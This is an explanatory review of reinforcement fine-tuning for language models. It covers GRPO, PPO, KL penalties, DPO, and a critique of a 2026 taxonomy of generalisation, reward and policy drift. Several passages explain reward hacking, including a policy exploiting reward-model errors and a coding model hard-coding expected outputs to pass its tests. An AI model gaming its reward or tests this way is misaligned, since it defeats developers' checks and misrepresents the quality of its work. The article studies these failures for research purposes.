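# Kinds of drift in reinforcement fine-tuning: generalisation, reward, policy and entropy

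## What is reinforcement fine-tuning, and what can drift in it?

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) is further training of a language model on its own outputs. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers apply RFT after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They have used it to improve mathematical reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

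In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. In both cases the score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the quality that developers want, and the two can differ.

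Researchers have sorted what goes wrong in this training into three kinds of drift: worse performance outside the training distribution, exploitation of an inaccurate reward, and a policy that moves too far from where it began or loses its diversity. "Drift" also has an older and stricter meaning in the study of data streams, and the two uses fit together less neatly than the shared word suggests. (The abbreviation RFT is ambiguous too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the main algorithms, uses it for rejection sampling fine-tuning, where a model trains on those of its own answers that pass a correctness filter.)

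### The training loop

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is a whole response. The policy π produces response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x). Models write in word fragments called tokens, and π(y|x) is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run of this kind, which trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Responses sampled during training are called rollouts. A program scored each rollout on whether its final answer was correct and whether its reasoning was between the right tags, weighting the two equally. It placed no other constraint on the reasoning. The algorithm then turned the scores into advantages and updated the parameters. After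 10,400 steps, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The advantage is the least obvious part. It is the score of a response minus a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on that prompt, so a mediocre answer to an easy question gets no credit for the question being easy. The update then moves the parameters along

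advantage × gradient of log π(y|x)

where the gradient is the direction that makes y more probable. A positive advantage pushes the response up and a negative one pushes it down.

A toy case small enough to compute by hand is useful here. One prompt has four possible responses, and before training the policy gives them these probabilities:

- A, 0.4: correct, by the common method
- B, 0.1: wrong but persuasive
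- C, 0.2: correct, by a rare method
- D, 0.3: wrong

The model's accuracy is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose ten rollouts match its probabilities exactly, and a checker gives 1 to each of the six correct ones and 0 to the rest. The average score is 0.6, so A and C get an advantage of +0.4 while B and D get −0.6. The checker scores only correctness, so it makes no difference that C is unusual or that B is persuasive. A reward model trained on human judgements might well score B differently.

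### Two ways to compute the update: PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) predates its use on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It gets its baseline from a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. It also reuses data: the policy produces a batch of samples, and the algorithm makes several passes over that batch before collecting another. After the first adjustment the current policy is no longer the one that produced the samples, so PPO multiplies each advantage by a probability ratio,

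π(action) / π_old(action)

where π_old is the policy that did the sampling, and it clips the ratio so that a single batch cannot reward a very large move.

For language models the value function is a nuisance. It is typically a second network about as large as the policy, and the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train an estimate for every token along the way. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, drops it and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

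advantage of rollout i = (score i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the toy case the standard deviation is 0.49, so the correct responses get an advantage of about +0.82 and the wrong ones about −1.22. In the basic version every token of a response gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a bad step in a solution that reached the right answer. The quality of the baseline depends on the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

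If all the rollouts in a group are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group contributes no gradient except from any penalty term. GRPO therefore learns from prompts that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and the set of these prompts changes as the policy improves.

### KL divergence and entropy

Two quantities describe how a policy has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares it with a reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from before RFT:

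KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. In this order, it averages over the trained policy's responses, so it is large when the policy favours responses that were improbable under the reference. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the usual estimate, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, is to sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences.

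Entropy needs no reference. It measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. The toy policy has an entropy of 0.37 + 0.23 + 0.32 + 0.36 = 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely responses. Work on RFT more often reports token-level entropy. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes it by applying the same formula to the probabilities of the next token at one position in a response. Neither version measures how many different methods a model uses, so a model that always solves a problem the same way can still have high entropy if its wording varies.

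The policy can also change in a way that raises KL but leaves entropy the same. If the probabilities of A and B in the toy case are swapped, so that the persuasive wrong answer has 0.4 and the common correct one 0.1, entropy is unchanged at 1.28 nats, but accuracy halves to 0.3 and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.42.

### The KL-regularised optimum, and how DPO uses it

Much of RLHF maximises reward minus a charge for distance:

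average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in what the policy generates. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss.

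This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and divide by Z(x), the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting π* into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = −(average r) / β + KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log Z(x)

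The last term does not depend on π, and the rest is the objective divided by −β. So maximising the objective is the same as minimising the distance to π*, which is zero only at π*.

For the toy case, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum at two values of β is:

| | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, common) | 0.400 | 0.535 | 0.659 |
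| B (wrong, persuasive) | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| C (correct, rare) | 0.200 | 0.268 | 0.329 |
| D (wrong) | 0.300 | 0.148 | 0.009 |
| Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.803 | 0.988 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

A stays twice as likely as C throughout, because responses with equal reward keep their reference ratio. Eliminating the wrong answers requires losing some entropy. The optimum at β = 0.25 has almost perfect accuracy, yet it lies slightly further from the reference than the disastrous swap of A and B did.

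Real runs often differ from this picture. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to movement since the last replacement. Lambert reports that some 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no such penalty. At β = 0 the formula no longer applies. Any policy that gives only A and C is then optimal, whatever the split between them, even if it never gives C.

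Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same solution and runs it backwards. If π* follows from the reward, then the reward follows from π*: it equals β · log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, says that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore write a loss with no reward model in it. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l it is

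−log σ( β · log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight.

Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of taste. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, list it among the core algorithms of RFT. Rafailov and colleagues say that it works "without explicit reward modeling or reinforcement learning", which is accurate as a description of the mechanics. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, but it trains on pairs fixed in advance, and the policy neither generates rollouts during training nor receives scores for them. If the policy starts producing a new kind of bad answer,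 nothing in the data will correct it.

*DeepSeekMath* offers suggestive evidence on how much the missing loop matters, though it used rejection sampling, not DPO. One model trained on correct answers sampled from the starting model, and another on correct answers sampled from the policy as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but later the second scored clearly higher on both benchmarks. We would expect this pattern if stale samples do little harm until the policy has moved away from the starting model.

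### Four things that can change or disagree

The distribution of prompts can change between training and use, when users ask kinds of questions that the training didn't cover. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training covered only reasoning tasks, performed poorly in areas such as writing and open-domain question answering.

Training is meant to change the policy, and every useful update does. As the toy case showed, we cannot tell from the distance alone whether the policy has improved or been damaged.

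The accuracy of the proxy reward can change even when the reward model does not, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains. Before the reinforcement stage, the reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses from the initial model. It generally cannot reproduce human judgement everywhere, so training selects the parameters with the smallest average error on the initial model's outputs. Once the policy changes after the first step, different parameters would generally give the smallest error on its outputs, but training keeps using the old ones. Even unlimited comparisons of the initial model's outputs would not fix this, because the policy now produces a different distribution of outputs.

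The obvious fix is to collect new human comparisons during training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the usual practice, but notes that accumulated errors are hard to correct with feedback once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. Developers have often preferred a checker where it can replace the reward model. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

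The last item is a mismatch, at the same moment, between the distribution that produced the rollouts and the one being updated. The basic update formula is correct for rollouts from the current policy, but the rollouts usually come from a slightly older one. As *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, the probability ratio in GRPO is meant to approximate the update that fresh rollouts would have given. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the policy generated 8,192 responses at a time, which the training code split into 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy had already changed 15 times since generating them. Lambert adds causes unrelated to batch size, such as differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, and long tool-using tasks of more than twenty turns. The ratio equals one only under what Wang and colleagues call strict on-policy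 training, where the sampling policy and the updated policy are the same.

This gap is rollout mismatch, which some papers call "policy drift". Others use that name for distance from the reference model. A run can have a lot of one and almost none of the other. For example, a policy that updates after every fresh batch has no mismatch but can still end up very far from its reference.

### Concept drift

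The older meaning of drift comes from research on data streams, where a model has to predict labels for data that keep arriving. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels y:

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_t+1(X, y)

The joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(y|X), how likely each label is for a given input. Drift is virtual if only P(X) changes, and real if P(y|X) changes. A tax adviser faces virtual drift when more of the questions are about inheritance, and real drift when parliament changes the inheritance tax rate, because the same question then has a new answer.

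Researchers use these terms differently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors call virtual drift "data drift" and keep "concept drift" for the real kind. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) find several competing definitions of virtual drift and choose one in which every input seen so far keeps its label. They also describe a variety they call zoom-in drift, in which inputs concentrate in a region that was thinly represented before, revealing that the model has learned the correct labels there only approximately. The labels themselves do not change.

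The reward model in RLHF is in nearly the same situation. Its input is a prompt with a response, and its label is a human judgement. When the policy changes, the mix of inputs changes, but how people would judge a given response does not. Ackermann and colleagues classify this problem as covariate shift, the statistical term for a change in inputs alone. In the toy case, B makes up a tenth of the reference model's responses. A reward model that has seen few examples of B may overrate it, which does little harm until training makes B common.

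Changes in the policy do not fit this scheme well. Each update changes π(y|x), where y is the model's own output, whereas real drift is a change in P(y|X), where y is the correct label. If the right answer is still A or C, a policy that shifts towards B has got worse at a task that has not changed. Real drift would need the answer key or people's preferences to change, and neither does in a run with a fixed set of answers or comparisons.

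The source of the change also differs. In the tax example, it comes from clients and parliament, not from the adviser. In RFT, the policy generates the responses it learns from next, and the reward model has to score those same responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the case where the policy and reward model learn together from such samples.

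## Where does the three-part division come from?

The three-part division comes from the second paragraph of the introduction to *Towards Robust Endogenous Reasoning*, an April 2026 preprint by Yang, Yu and colleagues. They study RFT for models that take images as well as text, and test their method on chest X-rays and driving scenes. The paragraph sorts earlier research into three lines of work, each about a different kind of drift. Jie Lu, one of the four authors, also led *Learning under Concept Drift*, the review with the formal definition of concept drift, which probably explains why they describe all three problems as drift.

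### The paragraph and the works it cites

They define generalisation drift as "performance degradation on data beyond the training distribution" and cite three works for it, including *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu and colleagues and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals the OOD Forgetting in SFT* by Jin and colleagues. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, and OOD means out-of-distribution.) Judging by its subject, a study by Wang, Wu and colleagues of out-of-distribution reasoning in the coding of hospital diagnoses also belongs here. The first two titles suggest that SFT does the damage and reinforcement learning repairs it, which would make them odd evidence for a kind of drift in reinforcement fine-tuning.

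They describe reward drift as "the tendency of policies to exploit the inaccuracies of reward models", which takes the model away from what people intended. The three works cited here are *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* by Fu and colleagues, *RRM* by Liu and colleagues, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* by Miao and colleagues. All three full titles include "reward hacking", and none includes "drift". The description is also too narrow because it covers only learned reward models. It would exclude a coding model that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, although that model also exploits an inaccurate proxy.

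The remaining line of work, "policy drift and entropy collapse", concerns training that moves the policy too far from its reference model or makes its outputs much less diverse. Yang and colleagues cite five works on it, including *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* by Ren and Sutherland and *Beyond Reverse KL* by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, which extends DPO to other measures of divergence.

The "or" in that description joins two different things, the policy's distance from its reference and its loss of variety. In the toy case, swapping the probabilities of A and B moved the policy 0.42 nats from its reference but left its entropy unchanged. It is clearer to call the distance "policy deviation" and to keep "entropy collapse" and "diversity collapse" for the loss of variety.

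Yang and colleagues then claim that all three lines of work "fundamentally treat drift as a phenomenon induced by exogenous environmental or data-centric factors". Exogenous means from outside the model. On their account, this leaves out instability inside the reasoning, which they call endogenous reasoning drift. This is a change in the model's distribution that arises while it generates its reasoning and needs no outside disturbance. The rest of the paper defines this drift and proposes a training method to counter it.

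### How much weight the division can bear

Yang and colleagues use the paragraph to show a gap that they then fill, which is normal in an introduction but not in a survey. They don't explain how they chose the eleven works, and they cite them only in the introduction. Their related-work section is instead divided into reinforced fine-tuning, multi-modal reasoning and concept drift. Their reference list omits *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the long 2023 review that covers both flawed reward models and lost diversity. It also omits the paper by Ackermann and colleagues on how a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, which bears directly on whether the cause is external.

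According to a notice on the preprint, its authors have submitted it to the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes journals, for possible publication. The text still reads like a draft in places. For example, the related-work section has two nearly identical paragraphs on alternatives to standard RLHF.

The three-way division of papers only has to be convenient, but the claim about external causes attributes an assumption to eleven research teams, so it needs more support. Yang and colleagues make the claim in one sentence and don't quote any of the eleven teams to support it. The claim also fits poorly with their description of the third group of papers as examining "training dynamics", which are hardly part of the environment.

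### Did the authors' earlier paper have it?

*Walking the Tightrope* (Yang, Lu and Yu, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method. The paper came out as a preprint in May 2025 and was presented at the NeurIPS conference that year. The three-part division isn't in the preprint, the abstract of the conference version or the project page.

In 2025 the authors also gave a different cause for the drift they were studying. They wrote that the basic difficulty in RFT was "non-stationary environmental dynamics", together with uneven disease frequencies, noise and sparse data, and that these produced a hidden concept drift in the model's reasoning. A year later they presented drift in the reasoning as independent of the environment, and attributed the environmental explanation to other people's work.

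Both papers use the same example. A model reasoning about a chest X-ray is about equally likely to write "lung opacity" or "opacity", but swapping one for the other sharply changes its diagnoses. In the 2025 caption, Yang and colleagues attribute the change to non-stationarity, but in the 2026 caption they attribute it to the small replacement itself. So the distinction between external and internal drift is a later interpretation of an example they already had.

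Part of the trouble is that Yang and colleagues use "non-stationary" to describe a fixed dataset. The 2025 experiments used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 371,920 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Yang and colleagues call it a non-stationary environment because a few diseases account for most confirmed diagnoses, many diagnoses are uncertain, and 40.87% of the patients have two or more diseases. None of these is a change over time, so the collection is stationary under the definition in *Learning under Concept Drift*. "Environmental or data-centric factors" can therefore include permanent features of a dataset as well as changes in the world.

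The 2025 paper was more careful in one respect, because its subtitle distinguishes beneficial from detrimental drifts, while the three categories of 2026 list only harms. The aim in 2025 was to keep the changes that adapt a model to medicine and remove those that mislead it.

### "Policy drift" has at least two meanings

*SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy drift" for distance from the base model, the model before fine-tuning. This is close to the first half of the double category, but the paper is about supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from several stronger models. That method uses no reward or rollouts, so distance from a starting model isn't specific to RFT.

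*SoFT* also measures the distance in the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty. It computes KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ), where π_0 is the base model and π_θ the trained one, at successive positions in held-out demonstrations. The order matters when a model loses an option. Suppose training in the toy case moves nearly all of C's probability to A, so that A has 0.599 and C has 0.001. The RLHF order averages over the trained policy's responses and gives 0.24 nats. The *SoFT* order averages over the base model's responses and gives 0.90 nats, because a fifth of those responses are C, which the trained policy has almost stopped producing. Two reports of "KL from the base model" for this policy could therefore differ by a factor of nearly four.

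Jing and colleagues treat this distance separately from performance on unfamiliar tasks. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the average score on tasks related to the training data from 23.95 to 27.20, but lowered the average on other benchmarks from 37.84 to 36.67. Their method raised both averages, with about a tenth of the policy drift. At 7 billion parameters, however, a rival method stayed closer to the base model in how often it used each token, but kept fewer of the base model's successes.

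Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, mean something else by the phrase. They train agents, models that act over many steps, to write code that operates everyday applications. For them, policy drift is movement of the distribution that produces the rollouts away from the one that the update assumes, or in other words rollout mismatch. They list four causes and a remedy for each:

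- Repeated training on the same tasks reinforces the same successful patterns, and entropy falls. They add a KL penalty towards the base model.
- Several updates reuse one batch of rollouts, so the later ones learn from an older policy. They make a single update per batch.
- Many training programs average the loss within each response before averaging across responses. A token in a 1,000-token response then counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response, which steers the policy towards short attempts. They average over all the agent's tokens at once.
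- Rewards for partial progress contain errors of their own. They reward only a completely correct result.

Only the reuse of rollouts clearly fits their definition. A single update per batch removes the mismatch, and Pu and colleagues confirmed from their logs that the probability ratio was always one. They still wanted the KL penalty, because a policy can narrow over many updates even if each update uses fresh rollouts. In practice, their "policy drift" covers mismatch, falling entropy and a flawed reward, which *Towards Robust Endogenous Reasoning* separates. The item on falling entropy would go under entropy collapse there, and the item on partial rewards under reward drift.

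They overstate the benefit of rewarding only full success when they argue that it leaves no proxy to drift towards. It removes the errors of partial credit, but their reward still comes from unit tests, small programs that check the outcome of a task. A result can pass every test and still be wrong in a way that nobody thought to check.

### "Reward drift" can mean that the target moves

In the 2026 division, reward drift can occur even when the reward stays the same. Elsewhere, the phrase would naturally mean that the reward itself changes over time.

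*Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization* (2026) includes an example from control rather than language models. In CartPole, a standard test problem, a program moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. The experiment gradually shifts the pole's target angle during training, so behaviour that earned a high reward early on earns less later. Two versions of the learning method performed similarly with a fixed target, but one maintained a clearly higher total reward when the target moved.

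The equivalent in RLHF would be a change in what people prefer. For example, users might come to want shorter answers, and a reward model trained on last year's comparisons would then reward answers that are too long. In concept drift terms, this is real drift, whereas exploiting a fixed reward model involves only virtual drift.

The two senses of reward drift call for nearly opposite remedies. If preferences have changed, the policy should follow the new ones, and a strong penalty for moving away from the old reference model would hold it back. If the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model, it should stop following the reward, and the same penalty might help. Someone who reads only that a method "handles reward drift" cannot tell which problem it addresses.

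### What each category measures

The table uses the narrower names and splits the double category into its parts. Like the 2026 paragraph, it leaves out rollout mismatch.

| Category | What changes | Relative to what | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation drift | Performance on data outside the training distribution | The model's performance on the same data before RFT | Accuracy on benchmarks unlike the training tasks |
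| Reward drift | How far the proxy reward overrates the policy's outputs | The true reward | Proxy score compared with human judgement, a stronger reward model or a stricter check |
| Policy deviation | The probabilities that the policy gives to responses | The reference model | KL divergence |
| Entropy collapse | The spread of next-token probabilities | The policy's own value earlier in training | Average token-level entropy |
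| Diversity collapse | The variety of whole responses or solution methods | The variety before RFT | Number of distinct answers or methods; pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct |

A training program can compute KL divergence and token entropy at every step from the models' own probabilities, without checking whether any answer is right. Generalisation drift has to be measured on a set of outside tasks, so the result depends on which tasks the researcher picks. *SoFT*, for instance, counts telecoms customer-service tasks as outside the distribution after training on retail and airline ones, which is a much smaller change than going from mathematics to creative writing.

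Reward drift is the hardest kind to observe during training. If developers could easily compute the true reward, they would train on it. Instead, they have to compare the training reward with a better proxy, and this comparison can't reveal errors that both proxies share.

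## What is generalisation drift?

Yang and colleagues define generalisation drift by its symptom, which is worse performance on data outside the training distribution. This symptom has two possible causes. The model may have kept all its old abilities but be given questions that its training did not cover, or the training may have made it worse at those questions, which is called forgetting. Only the first cause requires a change in the data.

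### A two-task example

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on each of two types of task. RFT covers only type 1. It raises accuracy there to 0.9, and lowers accuracy on type 2 to 0.5. What users experience then depends on what they ask:

| Share of type 1 / type 2 | Before RFT | After RFT | After RFT, if type 2 had stayed at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
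| 10% / 90% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The same training run improves the average by 26 points for one group of users and worsens it by 6 points for the other. The average doesn't change when a quarter of the questions are of type 1.

Most of the drop from 0.86 to 0.54 happens because the improvement was narrow, not because of forgetting. In the last column, no score is lower than before training, yet the average still falls by 24 points when the mix changes. Forgetting accounts for the difference between the last two columns, which is 1 point on one mix and 9 on the other.

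To measure forgetting, we have to compare two models on the same data (0.6 against 0.5). Comparing one model on two sets of data (0.9 against 0.5) shows how uneven its abilities are, though part of the gap may be because one set is harder. A developer who tests only on fresh questions of type 1 will see 0.9 and no sign of forgetting or uneven abilities.

### Card games and street directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on changed versions of two tasks. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model has to write an equation that equals 24, using the numbers on four playing cards once each. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, V-IRL, the model navigates real streets by following written directions. It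 chose among compass directions in training, and among turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

Each task had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the appearance. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and tested in other cities. They first gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some SFT so that it answered in a usable format, then continued with either PPO or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation.

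| Changed test (% correct) | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

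RL improved every score and SFT lowered every score, but after RL the model still failed on about 85% of hands under the new card rule. The SFT model's score of 1.3% is far below what random guessing among four kinds of turn should give, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions. That would be a failure to follow a changed instruction, and little evidence about whether the model had lost its spatial reasoning.

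Part of the RL gain also came from the way Chu and colleagues set up the task. A program checked each answer and reported the result to the model, which could then try again. With ten of these steps, RL raised the score on the text card game under the new rule by 5.99 points. With one step and the same amount of computation, the gain was 0.48 points. RL without retries therefore avoided the damage that SFT did, but hardly improved on the starting model under the new rule.

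Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced the comparison and examined the SFT stage more closely by testing many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In the card game, Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and a Qwen model's peaked at 120 of 800. Both then declined, even though the error on unseen hands under the old rule kept falling. The usual check for overfitting would have missed this decline, because it compares performance on training data with performance on held-out data from the same distribution.

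RL from the end of SFT recovered lost ability but never beat the SFT peak. This qualifies the claim in the title of Chu and colleagues' paper, because whether RL looks like an improvement depends on whether we compare it with the end of SFT or with the best SFT checkpoint. The two sets of results are compatible if the starting model in the earlier experiment was already past its peak, since more SFT would then make it worse and RL would recover some of the lost ability.

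However, the peak is a demanding baseline because a developer can only find it by testing on the changed rule, and in practice nobody knows in advance which rule will change. Jin and colleagues accept this, and compare RL to early stopping and similar methods that limit overfitting without anyone having to pick the best checkpoint by hand.

The repair also worked only from a middle range of checkpoints, from 420 to 1,200. Jin and colleagues attributed this to the balance of rewards, because PPO needs a mixture of successes and failures. In their runs, it worked when the SFT model's accuracy under the training rule was roughly between 0.4 and 0.8. Chu and colleagues had also seen RL fail at both ends of this range. All their runs without SFT failed because the checker could not score the base model's rambling answers, and RL could not repair a checkpoint that had gone through far too much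 SFT.

According to Jin and colleagues, one reason a checker would preserve something that SFT damages is that many hands have several correct equations. SFT trains on the one in the dataset and makes all the others less likely, including correct ones. In the earlier toy case, if the demonstrations contained only A, SFT would make C (correct, by a rare method) less likely, along with the two wrong answers. A checker would give A and C the same reward. The choice of demonstrations also matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, proposes narrowing the gap between SFT and RL by filtering the SFT data.

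As their titles suggest, both papers mostly document damage from supervised fine-tuning, which RL avoided or partly undid.

### From mathematics to everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a larger shift than a change in the value of a king. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they tested how training on mathematics affects unrelated abilities. They evaluated more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with RL transferred their gains better than those trained with SFT. Because the models also differed in many other ways, the researchers ran a controlled comparison as well.

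Huan and colleagues compared SFT and RL by starting from Qwen3-14B-Base in both cases and using the same mathematics questions. For SFT, a larger model generated solutions with extended reasoning, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. For RL, the model generated its own solutions, and they trained it using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Before | After SFT | After RL |
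|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

As in the two-task example, SFT greatly improved performance in mathematics but lowered the score for following instructions by 27 points. RL did not lower the score on any of the twelve benchmarks compared.

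Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on the other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplying by 100. For tasks that need little reasoning, this index is −41.2 for SFT and +29.3 for RL. Most of the RL figure comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the RL index drops to about 5. A score of 10 on conversational questions is also suspiciously low for a model of this size. The base model may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the expected form, in which case RL taught it that form.

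Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when that gain is small. Huan and colleagues trained a second SFT model on solutions without extended reasoning. It learned little mathematics, so its index on other reasoning tasks is 741.5, against 79.6 for the RL model. The individual scores are better evidence. They support the claim that RL on mathematics did little harm elsewhere, which is more modest than a claim of broad transfer.

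The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the reward. Both methods used the same questions, but SFT trained the model on another model's answers, while RL trained it on its own. Either the reward or the source of the answers could have protected the other abilities.

Training can change behaviour as well as ability. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour that the training did not target, such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, agreeing with users against the evidence, and accepting shutdown. The average change, ignoring direction, was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR.

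Some of that will be noise. Elcock and colleagues therefore used a test of equivalence, which asks whether the data can rule out a change of more than five points. Four models and 15 aspects give 60 combinations:

| | Shifted | Equivalent to before | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| RLVR | 3 | 47 | 10 |

After SFT, 28 of the 60 scores improved and 30 got worse. The three shifts after RLVR all occurred in the largest Llama model, which got better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal) and endorsed fewer stereotypes but fabricated more answers, so averaging these into one score would hide all three.

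Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to SFT for two models. The strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 points to 2.29, cancelling improvements as well as harms. The RLVR runs also had a KL penalty, which may explain some of their stability, but SFT with a penalty still changed behaviour more than RLVR did.

### Why RL disturbs less

A possible explanation is that RL changes the model's internals less than SFT does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, in RL and SFT models trained from the same base model on identical data. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then stabilised, while RL changed features more slowly and kept most of the base model's representations.

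They then tested whether particular features cause the better generalisation. Using problems that the RL model solved and the base model failed, they identified a small set of features that mattered across tasks. Disabling these features made the RL model generalise significantly worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its performance. These interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation, and they also suggest that some of what RL brings out was already available in the base model.

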